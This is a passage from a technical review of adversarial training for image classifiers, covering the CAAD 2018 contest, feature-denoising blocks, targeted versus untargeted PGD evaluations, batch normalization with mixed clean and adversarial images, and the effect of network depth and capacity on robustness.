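The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018, the successor to the 2017 contest, had a much stricter scoring rule. It counted an image as correct only if the defence classified every attacker's version of it correctly. The perturbation limit was ε = 32, twice what Xie and colleagues had used in training.

They first tried this rule on ImageNet with the five best attacks from 2017:

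| Defence | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Winner of the 2017 contest | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 | 43.1% |
| ResNet-152, four null blocks | 44.1% |
| ResNet-152, four dot-product non-local blocks | 46.2% |
| ResNet-152, four Gaussian non-local blocks | 46.4% |
| ResNet-152, a Gaussian block after every residual block | 49.5% |

The 2017 winner had averaged 95.3% under the more lenient rules of its own contest. Under the stricter rules, it scored 13.4% when the two strongest of the five attacks were excluded.

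Here, too, adversarial training mattered more than the blocks. The local filters scored between 43.6% and 44.4%, about the same as the null block, so their advantage in the white-box tests did not carry over. Only non-local smoothing clearly helped. Adding a denoising block after every residual block gave the largest gain, 6.4 points over the plain network, but this version had many more blocks, and there was no null version of equal size for comparison.

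These attacks were probably easier to resist than the best transfer attacks available by then. They dated from 2017, before anyone had successfully trained an ImageNet network with PGD, so none of them could use such a network as a source. Kannan and colleagues had found that PGD-trained networks were effective sources for transfer attacks.

In the contest, an entry built on the method won the defence track with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, on a secret set of images resembling ImageNet. There were more than 20 submissions. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and all the other teams scored below 10%, many of them below 1%. The winning network was a ResNeXt-101, a relative of ResNet whose blocks split their computation into parallel groups, with denoising after every residual block.

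It did less well in white-box tests, keeping 56.0% accuracy under random-target PGD-10 but 40.4% under PGD-100, slightly less than the plain ResNet-152. Training settings differed a little, so the gap can't be firmly attributed to the architecture. Still, the network with the best score against unknown attackers was not the most robust to an attacker with the weights.

### The untargeted re-test

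All the white-box figures so far come from attacks aimed at random target classes. In 2019, Qin and colleagues tested the published ε = 16 networks with a stronger attack that could also aim for any wrong class. It maximized the logit of a wrong class minus the logit of the true class, instead of the usual loss. In the untargeted version, the wrong class was whichever one had the highest logit at each step. Each attack took 200 steps with Adam, an optimizer that adapts its step size, and started from 20 random points. It counted as successful if it worked from at least one of them.

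| Published network, ε = 16 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Success rate of random-target attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-152 with denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |

The denoising network, which had been 42.6% accurate against 2,000-step PGD, classified 75 of 1,000 images correctly under this attack, and the plain network classified 63 correctly. With so few images, the sampling error is about 0.8 points for each figure, so the difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence that denoising helps.

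The attack by Qin and colleagues differed from the original one in its loss, its optimizer, its random starts and its goal. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* isolates the effect of the goal, because it reports ordinary PGD against the plain ResNet-152 with and without a random target:

| Attack on the plain ResNet-152, ε = 16 | Random target | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 52.5% | 17.1% |
| PGD-100 | 41.7% | 7.3% |

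Running the attack for ten times as many iterations lowers accuracy by 10 or 11 points, while making it untargeted lowers accuracy by about 35 points. Ordinary untargeted PGD-100 already reduces accuracy to 7.3%, so the 20 random starts and the better optimizer can account for only a small part of the drop.

The attacker's goal can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a digital clock the logits 9 for digital clock, 7 for wall clock and 0 for teapot, and an attacker can shift the difference between any two logits by at most 5 within the perturbation limit. An untargeted attack easily succeeds because it only has to close the gap of 2 between digital clock and wall clock. A random target is far more likely to be a class like teapot, and that attack fails because it can close only 5 points of a gap of 9.

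The two groups' targeted-attack results are compatible. If an attacker makes the network predict the chosen class on 40.0% of images, it can classify at most 60.0% correctly, and Xie and colleagues found 39.2% correct after 2,000 attack steps. The network had already misclassified many of the remaining images before the attack.

Training only on random-target attacks may have widened the gap further. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* describes a ResNet-152 trained with altered labels and two-step attacks towards the "most confusing" class, the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability. Under random-target PGD-100 it scored 26.6%, 15 points below the plain network from Xie and colleagues. That lead disappeared under untargeted PGD-100, where the attacker could choose any class and the ResNet-152 scored 7.4% against the plain network's 7.3%. The paper suggests that the plain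 network did better against random targets because it was trained on the same kind of attack and with about ten times as much computation.

Engstrom and colleagues had objected to targeted training for this reason when they criticized logit pairing. The 39.2% and 42.6% validly measure how often the networks withstand an attacker who wants one particular, usually implausible label, but the 6.3% and 7.5% are the relevant figures for anyone who needs the correct label.

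The limit may also be part of the problem, as Qin and colleagues suspected. They trained a third network at ε = 16 with their own method. It scored 6.1%, and one attack on it erased the kerb beside a bobsled in a photograph.

### Later tests of the denoising blocks

Qin and colleagues also trained both architectures themselves at ε = 4, where untargeted accuracy is high enough for a meaningful comparison, and the denoising network did slightly worse. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019), which uses automated search to find robust architectures, tests denoising blocks on CIFAR-10. It adds them to a ResNet-18 and to RobNet-large, an architecture found by the search, then trains the networks on PGD-7 and attacks them with PGD-100.

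| Comparison | Clean, without blocks | Clean, with blocks | Under attack, without blocks | Under attack, with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ε = 16, random-target PGD-2000 | 62.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| ResNet-152, ε = 16, untargeted | 64.1% | 66.8% | 6.3% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-152, ε = 4, untargeted | 69.2% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 45.1% | 45.8% |
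| RobNet-large, CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 78.6% | 84.0% | 49.2% | 50.0% |

The gain under attack exceeds about one point only in the original random-target test. The largest effect in the table is on clean images, where RobNet-large gained 5.5 points. This fits the suspicion that the blocks help more by making adversarial training easier to fit than by filtering out noise, although the ResNet-18 gained almost nothing on clean images.

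In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the choice of architecture mattered more than denoising, and larger networks were not always more robust. RobNet-large, with 6.9 million parameters, beat the 11.2-million-parameter ResNet-18 by 4.1 points under attack. A ResNet-50, with 23.5 million parameters, was only 0.3 points better than the ResNet-18.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports better results for the published denoising network, which was clearly the most robust of eight ImageNet models under untargeted white-box attacks at a range of perturbation limits. But none of the other seven was a plain ResNet-152 with the same PGD training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the denoising blocks from that of the training. The paper attributes the robustness to the training. Against attackers who could only query the network, two defences that randomize the image usually did better,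 probably because random outputs disrupt such attacks.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) places the denoising block in a line of modules that plug into existing networks. Some later modules suppress channels that carry misleading features, separately for each image. Kim and colleagues objected that such features may still contain useful information, and designed a module that corrects them instead of discarding them. The 2018 experiments had run into the same difficulty, since the network could not learn at all when the smoothed features replaced the originals.

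## Clean images and batch normalization in ResNet-152, 2019

By 2019, researchers disagreed about whether adversarial training on ImageNet should include clean images. Kurakin and colleagues had advised mixing them into every batch, while Xie and colleagues had left them out, but the two groups' networks differed in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Xie and Yuille therefore used the feature-denoising recipe throughout, with a plain ResNet-152 and random-target PGD-30 at ε = 16, and varied the share of clean images. Removing all clean images nearly doubled accuracy under a 2,000-step attack. Xie and Yuille attributed the difference to batch normalization, but later tests only partly supported this explanation.

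### Varying the share of clean images

Xie and Yuille kept all the adversarial images in every batch and removed some or all of the clean originals. When all the originals were present, the clean and adversarial losses had equal weight.

| Clean images kept | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-500 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| 80% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 20.3% |
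| 60% | 75.5% | 54.6% | 40.3% | 23.5% | 15.3% |
| 40% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 40.2% | 33.6% | 29.1% |
| 20% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 40.6% | 34.6% | 32.1% |
| 0% | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Under PGD-10, the network trained with all the clean images was 3.7 points more accurate than the one trained with none. The order reversed between 20 and 100 attack steps, and at 2,000 steps the network trained without clean images was 18.3 points ahead. Testing only with PGD-10 would have favored keeping the clean images, which also raised clean accuracy to within a point of the 78.9% from ordinary training.

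Accuracy did not rise steadily in between. Removing 40% of the clean images lowered accuracy under PGD-2000 from 20.9% to 15.3%, and accuracy did not exceed 20.9% until 60% were removed. Xie and Yuille reported one result per setting, so the dip may be due to chance. But all five networks trained with some clean images lost between 2.5 and 8.4 points as the attack went from 500 to 2,000 steps, while the network trained without any lost 0.4. A longer attack would probably widen the gap.

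The gap was even wider when training used PGD-5. The network trained with all the clean images scored 0.0% under PGD-2000, while the one trained without any scored 35.9%, only 3.3 points less than with PGD-30 training. Training with five steps takes about a fifth of the computation of training with 30.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, so a network's features are distributed differently for each. As evidence, they cited the noisy feature maps from the denoising study and the classifiers that several groups had trained to tell adversarial images from clean ones. If so, the mean and variance of a mixed batch may fit neither kind of image.

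Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 2 and variance 4 on adversarial ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 1. The variance is 3.5, which is the average of the two variances (2.5) plus the squared distance of each mean from the joint mean (1). If the layer normalized each kind of image separately, the feature would have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on both. When the layer normalizes them together, the feature has mean −0.53 and standard deviation 0.53 on clean images, and mean 0.53 and standard deviation 1.07 on adversarial ones. The next layer has to process both distributions with the same weights.

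This doesn't obviously explain why the damage should appear only under long attacks. Badly scaled features should hurt under PGD-10 too, but the network trained on mixed batches did better against that attack.

### Separate layers and group normalization

Xie and Yuille tried two ways of keeping the statistics apart. The first, mixture batch normalization, gives every normalization layer two versions, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shares all the other weights. It comes from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019), which used it to raise clean accuracy. The second method replaces batch normalization with group normalization, which divides the channels into groups and computes a mean and variance within each group for each image separately, so the other images in the batch have no influence.

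| Training of ResNet-152 | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 62.3% | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Mixed, ordinary batch normalization | 78.0% | 56.2% | 20.9% |
| Mixed, separate layers (adversarial version in testing) | 64.4% | 51.8% | 38.3% |
| Mixed, group normalization | 67.5% | 52.1% | 39.0% |

Both methods restored nearly all the robustness that the clean images had cost, and accuracy levelled off after 500 steps.

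A network with separate batch normalization layers for clean and adversarial images has to use one set for every test image, because there is no way to tell which images an attacker has altered. With the clean set, the network reached 79.3% accuracy on clean images, slightly better than ordinary training. With the adversarial set, it performed much like a network trained only on adversarial images, losing most of the clean accuracy gained by mixing clean images into training. Group normalization was a better compromise, with 5.2 points more clean accuracy than adversarial-only training and almost the same robustness.

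The group normalization result was also the better evidence for the hypothesis. Separate batch normalization layers have separate means and variances, but also separate values of γ and β, the learned scale and offset, and either difference could explain the recovery. The network with group normalization had only one set of γ and β, so its result seemed to show that the statistics were to blame.

### Statistics or trainable parameters

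Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, tested the two explanations separately on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-50 networks on clean and adversarial images at ε = 4 and attacked them with untargeted PGD-40. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training with ordinary batch normalization, but stayed above 34% with two complete sets of batch normalization layers. A network with shared statistics but separate γ and β did equally well.

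Shared group normalization also left the network with almost no robustness, and separate γ and β fixed that too. Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the conflict between their results and Xie and Yuille's 39.0% to the random-target attack used to measure that figure. This is plausible, given how far untargeted attacks had lowered the accuracy of the adversarial-only ResNet-152. But the two studies also differed in the network, the perturbation limit and the training attack, which used two steps in one study and 30 in the other.

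Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments with a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, are harder to reconcile with the original explanation. This network normalizes each image separately, so a mixed batch cannot corrupt its statistics. Training on both clean and adversarial images still gave 82.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, compared with 76.9% and 56.2% for training on adversarial images alone. The researchers then trained separate clean and adversarial versions of the classification token, a learned vector processed along with the patches. The extra token added only 768 parameters to the network's 86 million, but using the adversarial version gave 77.7% clean and 49.9% robust accuracy. Robustness was still 6.3 points lower than without clean images, which agrees with the first half of Xie and Yuille's findings.

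Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, also tried the missing combination, separate statistics with shared γ and β. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with mixed batches and PGD-10. Besides PGD-10, they tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several strong attacks. Wherever the network had two versions of something, these figures come from the adversarial version:

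| Kept separate for clean and adversarial images | PGD-10, ε = 16 | AutoAttack, ε = 8 | AutoAttack, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 7.0% | 0.5% |
| Statistics | 21.9% | 43.0% | 10.6% |
| γ and β | 30.9% | 44.6% | 23.4% |
| Both | 31.7% | 46.2% | 23.1% |

At ε = 8, separating either the statistics or the trainable parameters, γ and β, recovered most of the robustness. At ε = 16, separating γ and β recovered all of it, while separating the statistics recovered less than half. The statistics therefore seem to matter, but less than the trainable parameters.

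Zhang and colleagues also swapped the statistics during training, normalizing adversarial images with the mean and variance of clean ones, and vice versa. At ε = 16, accuracy under AutoAttack was 22.4%, compared with 22.5% without the swap. Since using statistics from the wrong domain made so little difference, a blend of the two seems unlikely to do serious harm.

Zhang and colleagues also found a flaw in one piece of the original evidence. Xie and Yuille had plotted the stored means and variances for 20 channels of their ResNet-152, and the clean and adversarial versions differed markedly. But a layer's input depends on γ and β in the layers before it, and these also differed between the versions, so even identical images would have produced different statistics. When Zhang and colleagues passed clean and adversarial images through the same γ and β, the statistics were nearly the same.

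In a normally trained network, adversarial perturbations at ε = 16 shifted the statistics about as much as random noise of the same size. The noise lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 86.6%, while the perturbations lowered it to zero. The shift in the statistics is therefore a poor predictor of how much a perturbation lowers accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues instead proposed a two-task hypothesis, in which the two goals of mixed training, high clean accuracy and robustness, conflict unless the network has some separate parameters for each or something else reconciles them. As evidence, they kept ordinary batch normalization but gave the network two final layers, one for clean images and one for altered images, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 16 from 0.5% to 16.5%. Penalizing the difference between the outputs for clean and altered images raised it to 23.6% without any separate parameters.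 Logit pairing uses a similar penalty but had added only 2.1 points to mixed training on ImageNet, so this remedy may not carry over.

The two-task hypothesis fits the results under short attacks better. A network that must use the same parameters for clean and adversarial images can keep its clean accuracy and lower the adversarial loss by making the training attack fail, much as the Inception networks did with single-step attacks. Zhang and colleagues' network with no separate components for the two kinds of images appears to do this. Its accuracy is 93.7% on clean images, 29.9% under PGD-10 and 0.5% under AutoAttack. Xie and Yuille's mixed ResNet-152 shows a milder version of this pattern. Neither study tested the mechanism directly, and none of the later experiments repeated the original setting of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet at ε = 16.

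### The exception at ε = 8

Xie and Yuille noted that networks given mixed training with ordinary batch normalization could withstand strong attacks at smaller limits such as ε = 8, though they published no figures for this. They also cited earlier successes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They reasoned that smaller perturbations and simpler datasets bring the clean and adversarial domains closer together, making it easier for a network to learn features that suit both.

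Later results make the exception doubtful. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the network that shared everything between clean and adversarial images kept 49.8% accuracy under PGD-10 but only 7.0% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, Rebuffi and colleagues found almost no robustness at a smaller limit, ε = 4. On Tiny ImageNet, Mosbach and colleagues had already found mixed training clearly less robust than training without clean images. Xie and Yuille's networks may have looked robust at ε = 8 because the attacks had random targets. Their 30-step training attack may also have given real protection that the ten-step and two-step attacks in the later studies did not.

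### Stored statistics in training

Batch normalization also caused a problem unrelated to clean images. By the end of ordinary training, the batch statistics usually agree with the stored statistics used in testing. In Xie and Yuille's ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images, the means agreed but the variances of some channels did not. The network they tested therefore differed slightly from the one they had trained.

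They fixed this by using the stored statistics during the last ten of the 110 passes through the data, which took no extra computation. Accuracy under PGD-2000 rose from 39.2% to 42.2%, while clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD-10 barely changed. The fix raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.3 points in all 12 combinations of training method and attack length that they tried. The 42.2% nearly matches the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues had reached with four denoising blocks.

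Batch size had a smaller effect. With the fix in place, accuracy under PGD-2000 ranged from 41.9% with 8,192 images per batch to 43.3% with 2,048. Differences of about one percentage point between ImageNet networks may therefore be due to incidental settings such as batch size.

Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) encountered a more severe version of this inconsistency in *Fast AdvProp*. To save computation, they reused gradients from the attack to update the weights. Training became unstable when the attack used stored statistics and the updates used batch statistics, so they switched to batch statistics for both.

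### Networks without batch normalization

Other researchers suspected that batch normalization made networks vulnerable even with ordinary training. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) reports that networks with it lost considerably more accuracy under attack than networks without it. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, traced the effect to the stored statistics, which become inaccurate when adversarial images shift the inputs to a layer. The added vulnerability disappeared when they computed the statistics from the test batch, but that is practical only with large batches of test images.

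Removing the batch normalization layers has not solved the problem for adversarial training. According to Rebuffi and colleagues, a method proposed in 2022 for training ResNets without them kept accuracy on clean images high but reduced robustness to stronger attacks. One would expect this if the conflict lies in the training goals.

### Refitting only the normalization layers

The success of separate layers suggested that clean and adversarial images could share the same convolutional filters. To test whether filters trained on only one kind of image would also work for the other, Xie and Yuille took the ResNet-152 trained only on adversarial images and retrained just its batch normalization layers on clean images for a few passes. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, 5.9 points below the accuracy from ordinary training.

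They also tried the reverse, refitting an ordinary network's normalization layers on adversarial images, but its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. They concluded that the filters themselves need adversarial training.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, had more success with the reverse experiment in an easier setting, a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8:

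| Part of the network that saw adversarial images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Normalization statistics | 93.7% | 0.4% |
| γ and β | 22.9% | 14.7% |
| Normalization statistics, γ and β | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Whole network | 82.3% | 41.6% |

New statistics alone did not improve robust accuracy, but combining them with new γ and β, which make up only 0.15% of the network's parameters, achieved about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training. When Walter and colleagues trained the normalization layers in the same way on top of random filters, robust accuracy was only 2.0%, so the filters from ordinary training must have helped. Refitting reduced the weight of many channels, and they suspected that robustness came from switching off the most fragile features. Filters from ordinary training may contain too few robust features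 for this to work on ImageNet at ε = 16.

### Whether larger networks can learn both

Xie and Yuille took the failure of mixed training as a sign that ResNet-152 might be too small for adversarial images. Xie, Tan and colleagues had some evidence that larger networks handle clean and adversarial images together better. They trained EfficientNets, which increase in size from B0 to B7, with separate normalization layers for clean and adversarial images at ε = 4. On clean images, the networks were more accurate with the clean layers than with the adversarial ones, by 3.4 points in B0 but only 1.9 points in B7.

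They interpret the shrinking gap as a sign that large networks represent clean and adversarial images more similarly. The smaller gap may also mean that the two sets of γ and β differ less. With ordinary batch normalization, mixed training lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points for ResNet-50 and 1.4 points for ResNet-200, but raised it by 0.6 points for EfficientNet-B7.

These figures all measure clean accuracy. The Vision Transformer with 86 million parameters still lost all its robustness in mixed training, so size alone evidently does not remove the conflict. In their experiments with deeper networks, Xie and Yuille left out clean images and used stored statistics in the last ten passes.

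## Residual networks from 152 to 638 layers, 2019

Xie and Yuille also trained four networks deeper than ResNet-152, to see whether adversarial training benefits more from extra layers than ordinary training does. Accuracy under a 2,000-step attack rose from 42.2% with 152 layers to 46.7% with 638. They concluded that networks considered very deep for ordinary classification are still too small to fit adversarial images. The gain is probably real, but their experiment can't show that a lack of capacity limited ResNet-152.

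### The depth series

These networks have three layers in each residual block and two layers outside the blocks, so increasing the depth from 152 to 638 layers raises the number of blocks from 50 to 212. The ResNet-152 is the one trained with stored statistics in the last ten passes. The deeper networks used the same recipe, training only on adversarial images generated by random-target PGD-30 with ε = 16.

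| Network | Residual blocks | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 62.1% | 52.4% | 43.9% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 66 | 63.5% | 53.8% | 45.1% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 112 | 65.4% | 55.5% | 46.6% | 44.6% |
| ResNet-518 | 172 | 66.7% | 56.7% | 48.1% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 212 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 48.7% | 46.7% |

Accuracy under PGD-2000 rose by roughly 2.2 points per doubling of depth between 152 and 638 layers, a span of about 2.07 doublings. The rate was uneven, at 4.0 points per doubling up to 200 layers, then 1.1, 2.6 and 1.7 over the remaining steps. There is no clear sign that the gains were running out.

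The gain from the extra layers was nearly the same at every attack length, 4.8 points under PGD-10 and PGD-100 and 4.5 under PGD-2000, so the layers did more than increase the number of steps an attack needs.

The paper gives two different clean accuracies for ResNet-638. The text reports 68.7%, a gain of 6.1 points over ResNet-152, while the results table lists 67.2%, a gain of 5.1 points. A single misprint can't explain this, because the text implies 62.6% for ResNet-152 and the table lists 62.1%. The calculations here use the table's figures.

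Extra depth helped much less with ordinary training than with adversarial training. With ordinary training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points, and the improvement was marginal beyond ResNet-200. With adversarial training, the same increase in depth raised accuracy under PGD-2000 by 2.4 points.

Part of this contrast arises because the adversarially trained networks had more room to improve. After ordinary training, ResNet-152 misclassified 21.1% of clean images, so the 0.5-point gain from extra depth removed 2.4% of its errors. After adversarial training, it misclassified 57.8% of attacked images, and the 2.4-point gain from extra depth removed 4.2% of those errors. The second gain was about five times the first in percentage points, but less than twice the first as a share of errors.

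The deeper networks also improved on clean images, slightly more than they did under attack. The ratio of accuracy under PGD-2000 to clean accuracy, which Kurakin and colleagues had used to assess wider Inception networks, rose only from 0.68 to 0.69. If the ratio had not changed, ResNet-638 would have scored 45.7% under attack, so the rise in clean accuracy could account for 3.5 of the 4.5 points gained under attack. Depth mostly made these networks better classifiers overall, and hardly reduced the share of correct answers that an attack could overturn. The results still support the view that adversarial training makes extra layers more useful, since they helped so little in ordinary training.

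### Depth compared with cheaper changes

Several changes to the training of ResNet-152 had effects of similar size, and most of them took little or no extra computation:

| Change | Gain under PGD-2000 | Computation for training |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out all clean images | 18.3 points | lower |
| 638 layers instead of 152 | 4.5 points | about 3.6 times as much (estimate) |
| PGD-30 in training instead of PGD-5 | 3.3 points | about 5 times as much |
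| Stored statistics in the last ten passes | 3.0 points | unchanged |
| Batches of 2,048 images instead of 4,096 | 1.1 points | unchanged |

The estimate of ResNet-638's training time is extrapolated from the denoising study, in which a plain ResNet-101 took 38 hours on 128 GPUs and a ResNet-152 took 52. The 51 extra layers added 14 hours. If each further layer added the same amount of time, ResNet-638 would take about 185 hours, or nearly eight days.

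Increasing depth therefore improved robustness more than any other change except removing clean images, but it took a lot of extra computation. ResNet-200 scored only 0.5 points more than a ResNet-152 trained with the best batch size. Xie and Yuille did not try the smaller batches on the deeper networks, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up. Extra depth helped again in 2020, in networks with smoother activation functions.

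### Whether ResNet-152 was underfitting

A network underfits when it can't fit its training data well. After mixed training failed, Xie and Yuille suspected that ResNet-152 was underfitting. They reasoned that adversarial images follow a more complex distribution than clean ones and so need a larger network. Later experiments suggested that conflicting training goals caused the failure, so the claim about underfitting now depends on the depth series, which involved no clean images.

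The series doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because each additional block also adds weights and computation. Xie and Yuille didn't test a wider network with as many parameters as ResNet-638 or a ResNet-152 trained for 3.6 times as long, either of which might have done equally well. The fixed training length could also bias the comparison in either direction, since the shallow networks or the deepest ones may have needed more passes over the data to reach their best.

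They also trained only one network at each depth and gave no error bars. With 50,000 test images, the sampling error of each score is only about 0.2 points, but nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the training were repeated. The overall trend is unlikely to be luck, because if depth made no difference, five networks would rank in this order only once in 120 tries. The differences between successive depths are less certain, because none is larger than 1.6 points and changing the batch size alone had changed ResNet-152's score by almost as much.

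Every attack targeted a randomly chosen class. Untargeted attacks had removed most of the advantage of the denoising blocks, and they could also shrink the advantage of the deeper networks.

Accuracy on attacked training images would be the most direct test of underfitting, but Xie and Yuille published neither the training accuracy nor the training loss of any network in the series. ResNet-152 classified 42.2% of the attacked validation images correctly. If it classified only about 45% of attacked training images correctly, it was failing to fit them, and deeper networks should improve on both sets. If it classified 90% correctly, it had enough capacity for the training set but generalized poorly to new images. Even if training accuracy was low, a further check, such as a longer run of ResNet-152, would be needed to determine whether the network was too small or had not finished learning.

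Other experiments found evidence of the opposite problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that after a certain point, further adversarial training kept lowering the loss on attacked training images but raised the error on attacked test images. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the test error under PGD-10 was 43.2% at its best and 51.4% at the end of training. On ImageNet at ε = 4, it was 62.7% at its best and averaged 85.5% over the last five passes, although it varied a lot from pass to pass. Changing the network's size did not prevent the effect.

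Those networks kept fitting their training images better while becoming less robust on new ones, so adversarial training does not always lead to underfitting. Underfitting could still have limited ResNet-152 at ε = 16, where the attacker can change each pixel four times as much and the training images are much harder to fit.

### Capacity experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The idea that robustness needs more capacity was already prominent in 2017. Mądry and colleagues illustrated it with a drawing of two groups of points separated by a straight line. If an attacker may move each point by up to ε in each direction, the network must give the same answer everywhere in a square around that point. The straight line cuts through some of these squares, and only a much more winding boundary keeps them all on the correct side.

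They tested the idea on MNIST with a small convolutional network, which had layers of 2 and 4 filters followed by 64 fully connected units. They repeatedly doubled the size of every layer, up to 16 times the original, and trained each version on PGD examples. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or ε = 76.5 on a scale from 0 to 255. A limit this large is feasible because the digits are nearly black and white.

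Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, read from the resulting plot that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then climbed to about 95% at 3 million. The smallest networks had learned to give the same answer for every image, which yields 10% accuracy with ten digits. Ordinary training could turn the same small networks into accurate classifiers, so this is the clearest case of a network having enough capacity for clean images but too little for adversarial ones.

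For CIFAR-10, they compared a residual network with a version that had ten times as many filters in most layers, and so roughly a hundred times as many weights. The last column of the table gives the average loss on the images each network trained on:

| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 8 | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
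| Ordinary | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Training losses, which are missing from the ImageNet series, show that the simple network was underfitting with PGD training and that the extra width fixed this. With ordinary training, both networks fitted their training images almost perfectly. With PGD training, the simple network had a loss of 1.11, which corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the true class, while the wide network had a loss of 0.0218, or 98%.

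Widening the network did little for robustness on new images. With adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 2.5 under ordinary training, but it raised accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. The wide network fitted nearly all of its adversarial training images and still misclassified more than half of the adversarial test images. Adversarial training can use capacity that ordinary training can't, as Mądry and colleagues argued, but on CIFAR-10 most of the remaining adversarial error came from poor generalization.

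Extra width also failed to improve accuracy under PGD for networks trained with FGSM, which was 0.0% at either size, so added capacity helps only if the training attack is strong enough.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that wider networks remained vulnerable to the CW attack, Carlini and Wagner's optimization-based method, and concludes that capacity can't provide real robustness. This result is a good reason not to judge the effect of size by gradient attacks alone. However, the wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 46.8% accuracy under a PGD attack that used the CW loss, so its robustness was not specific to the loss used in training.

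### Tasks that provably require a more complex classifier

Xie and Yuille supported their reading by citing a theoretical paper, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran constructed artificial tasks that a simple classifier can solve accurately but only a more complex one can solve robustly.

In one example, the label is +1 or −1, and each of the input's 40,000 numbers equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%. A linear classifier can add the numbers and answer with the sign of the total. When the label is +1, the total averages 800 with a standard deviation of 200, so the classifier errs on about 3 inputs in 100,000. Random changes of up to 0.5 per number typically move the total by about 58, which rarely changes the answer. But an attacker who lowers every number by 0.5 lowers the total by 20,000, which makes almost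 any positive total negative.

Nakkiran proved that every linear classifier has this weakness. Its error rate under attack stays above a fixed constant, however many numbers the input has. A slightly more complex classifier completely undoes the attack by rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding them.

Some tasks have no fix as easy as rounding. Nakkiran described one in which the input is a random string of bits and one additional number that reveals the label. The label is a function of the bits that takes exponentially long to compute. A simple classifier reads the label from the additional number and is always right. An attacker can erase that number with a tiny change, and then the classifier has to compute the function from the bits. Any faster classifier does barely better than guessing under attack.

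These examples prove that such tasks exist. Nakkiran acknowledged that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature, though it could be replaced with one that is hard only for networks of a given size. Neither example suggests that networks become complex enough to classify photographs robustly somewhere between 152 and 638 layers. The arguments also assume that a robust classifier exists, and Nakkiran cited human vision to support this.

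The theory suggests why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In the first task, linear classifiers with weights of 0 or 1 are more accurate on clean data but more vulnerable to attack when they use more of the input. The rounding classifier avoids this trade-off, so the trade-off comes from the restriction to linear classifiers and not from the task. If something similar applies to ImageNet, a larger network should improve on both clean and attacked images, as the deeper ResNets did. However, their clean accuracy remained far below the 78.9% of an ordinary ResNet-152.

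Classifiers that are simple by standard statistical measures can also produce intricate-looking boundaries, as *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) points out. The drawing of points and squares therefore conveys an intuition about capacity, but a proof would need to define capacity.

### How large a robust network must be

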